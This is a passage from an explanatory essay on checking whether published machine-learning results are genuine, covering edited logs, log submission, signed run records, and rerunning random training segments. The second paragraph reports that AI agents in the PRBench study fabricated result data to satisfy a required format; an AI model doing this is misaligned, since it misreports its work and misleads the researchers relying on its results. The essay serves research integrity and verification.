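The procedure assumes that the logs are genuine. If someone changed seed c's score in the log from 70.4 to 73.9, row A would have a mean of 72.5 and a spread of 1.1. The stated convention would then fit the entire table, and the auditor would give it the best verdict. A genuine rerun of seed c could leave the same log, which is why the date of the record matters.

AI agents sometimes invent result files. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reimplement the calculations in 30 physics papers and save the results in a prescribed format. None of the agents fully succeeded on any task, and some fabricated data to satisfy the format. Those models were from early 2026, and newer ones may fail less often, but an auditor still can't treat a results file as proof that a program computed its contents.

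Examining the log more closely may not reveal whether it is false. Nguyen and colleagues made false training records by copying statistics from the last genuine stretch of training and adding a little noise, then tested three statistical detectors on them. Given one false run and one genuine run, the best detector rated the false one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

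#### Submitting logs with the paper

The easiest protection is to submit the logs before anyone asks. Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to submit the model's outputs and scoring code along with the logs, so that a reviewer can rerun the scoring. In a small trial with five reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one.

Once the conference has a copy, authors can't quietly change 70.4 to 73.9 when someone asks about the number, but they could have changed it before submission. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors may forge result files, and they don't present a good status as proof that the files are authentic.

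*Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reports that the computer-vision conference CVPR required a form about computing resources for 2026. Authors had to describe their hardware, but reporting the amount of computing was optional. That total would help auditors because it could reveal discarded runs. CVPR also accepted logs, though Hicsonmez and colleagues note that it wanted them mainly to measure computing use.

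#### Signed records

Ordinary logging tools let authors edit their own records. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose that an independent service sign each record instead. In their system, K-Veritas, the author adds a short prefix to the command that starts an experiment. A separate program then saves what the experiment prints, fingerprints the code before and after the run, and samples processor and memory use every second. The program sends a fingerprint of the whole record to the service, which signs it with a key the author never holds. Changing a single character of the record afterwards invalidates the signature.

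The service also counts every run started under the program, including those that fail. The count would therefore include a rerun of seed c, or all 20 attempts if the authors made 20 and kept the best. It would not include runs they started without the program.

Keita and Homan guarantee that a record other than the one the program made passes verification with probability at most ε_sig + ε_hash, where ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash is the chance of finding two records with the same fingerprint. Both are practically zero. The bound covers changes to the record, but the experiment could still be false from the start. An author could run a script that keeps the processor busy and prints chosen numbers, or tamper with the operating system so that the program sees false measurements. Anyone who stole the service's key could also sign any record they liked.

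The public registry had 43 records when Keita and Homan wrote. One covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds, and it includes a note that this was too short to judge whether the computer's activity looked genuine. Keita and Homan want conferences to begin with voluntary records and make them compulsory after three to eight years. A voluntary start seems sensible, since they support the system with a list of possible attacks rather than results from people who tried to cheat it.

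*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) applies the same idea to whole sessions of AI agents. The system detected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. But whoever holds its key can sign a false record, and later checks would not detect it. The software is experimental, it captured only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the test scenarios required, and no outside party has yet tried to verify its records.

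#### Rerunning short pieces of training

A signature can't show that the training took place, so Nguyen and colleagues test this by repeating small parts of it. The researcher saves the model at the start and end of each 50-step segment of training and publishes a fingerprint of these copies. After the fingerprint is published, the verifier picks some segments at random, reruns them from the saved copies and compares the results.

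If a share s of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them, the probability of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a tenth of a run's training was faked, checking ten segments gives the verifier a 65% chance of detecting it. A 95% chance requires 29 segments. In the experiments with ten segments, between 31% and 49% of such runs escaped detection, depending on the type of network, compared with the 35% given by the formula. Unlucky draws caused most of the gap between 49% and 35%.

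Rerunning a short segment of training from the same saved model with the same data should reproduce the original result almost exactly. This avoids the main weakness of retraining the model with new seeds, which could not distinguish 71.8 from 72.5 in the constructed table.

The method is still far from routine use. Checking the segments takes less than 1.5 seconds, but the verifier first has to train a reference model, so the total computation is 1.5 to 2.3 times that of training the model once. The largest model in the tests had about 500,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Nguyen and colleagues tried only one way of faking a run, and they haven't built the ledger.

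Nor would the method catch the edit to seed c. Every step of that training was genuine, and only the score in the log is false. To find the edit, the verifier would have to score the saved model again. The proposals therefore cover different parts of the route from training to the printed table:

| What could be false | Who could find out |
|---|---|
| The training | A verifier who reruns random segments, as Nguyen and colleagues propose |
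| The model's outputs | Someone who runs the saved model again |
| The score | A reviewer who reruns the scoring code, as Hicsonmez and colleagues propose |
| The log, if someone edited it later | Anyone with a signed record or an earlier copy |
| The average in the table | An auditor with the logs and the stated convention |

For most conferences, collecting logs at submission is the best place to start, because it needs no new software and prevents later edits. Signed records would add a count of the runs. Rerunning segments makes more sense for a few important results, at least until someone shows that it works on large models.

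A signed record of each run still wouldn't show how the authors combined the runs. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents record the evidence behind each claim as they work, and adds that high-stakes uses also need protection against tampering. Authors could get much of this benefit with K-Veritas by running the script that writes the table under the same program as the experiments. The signed record would then contain the script, its output and the five scores it averaged, so an auditor could read the convention for row A instead of searching for it.
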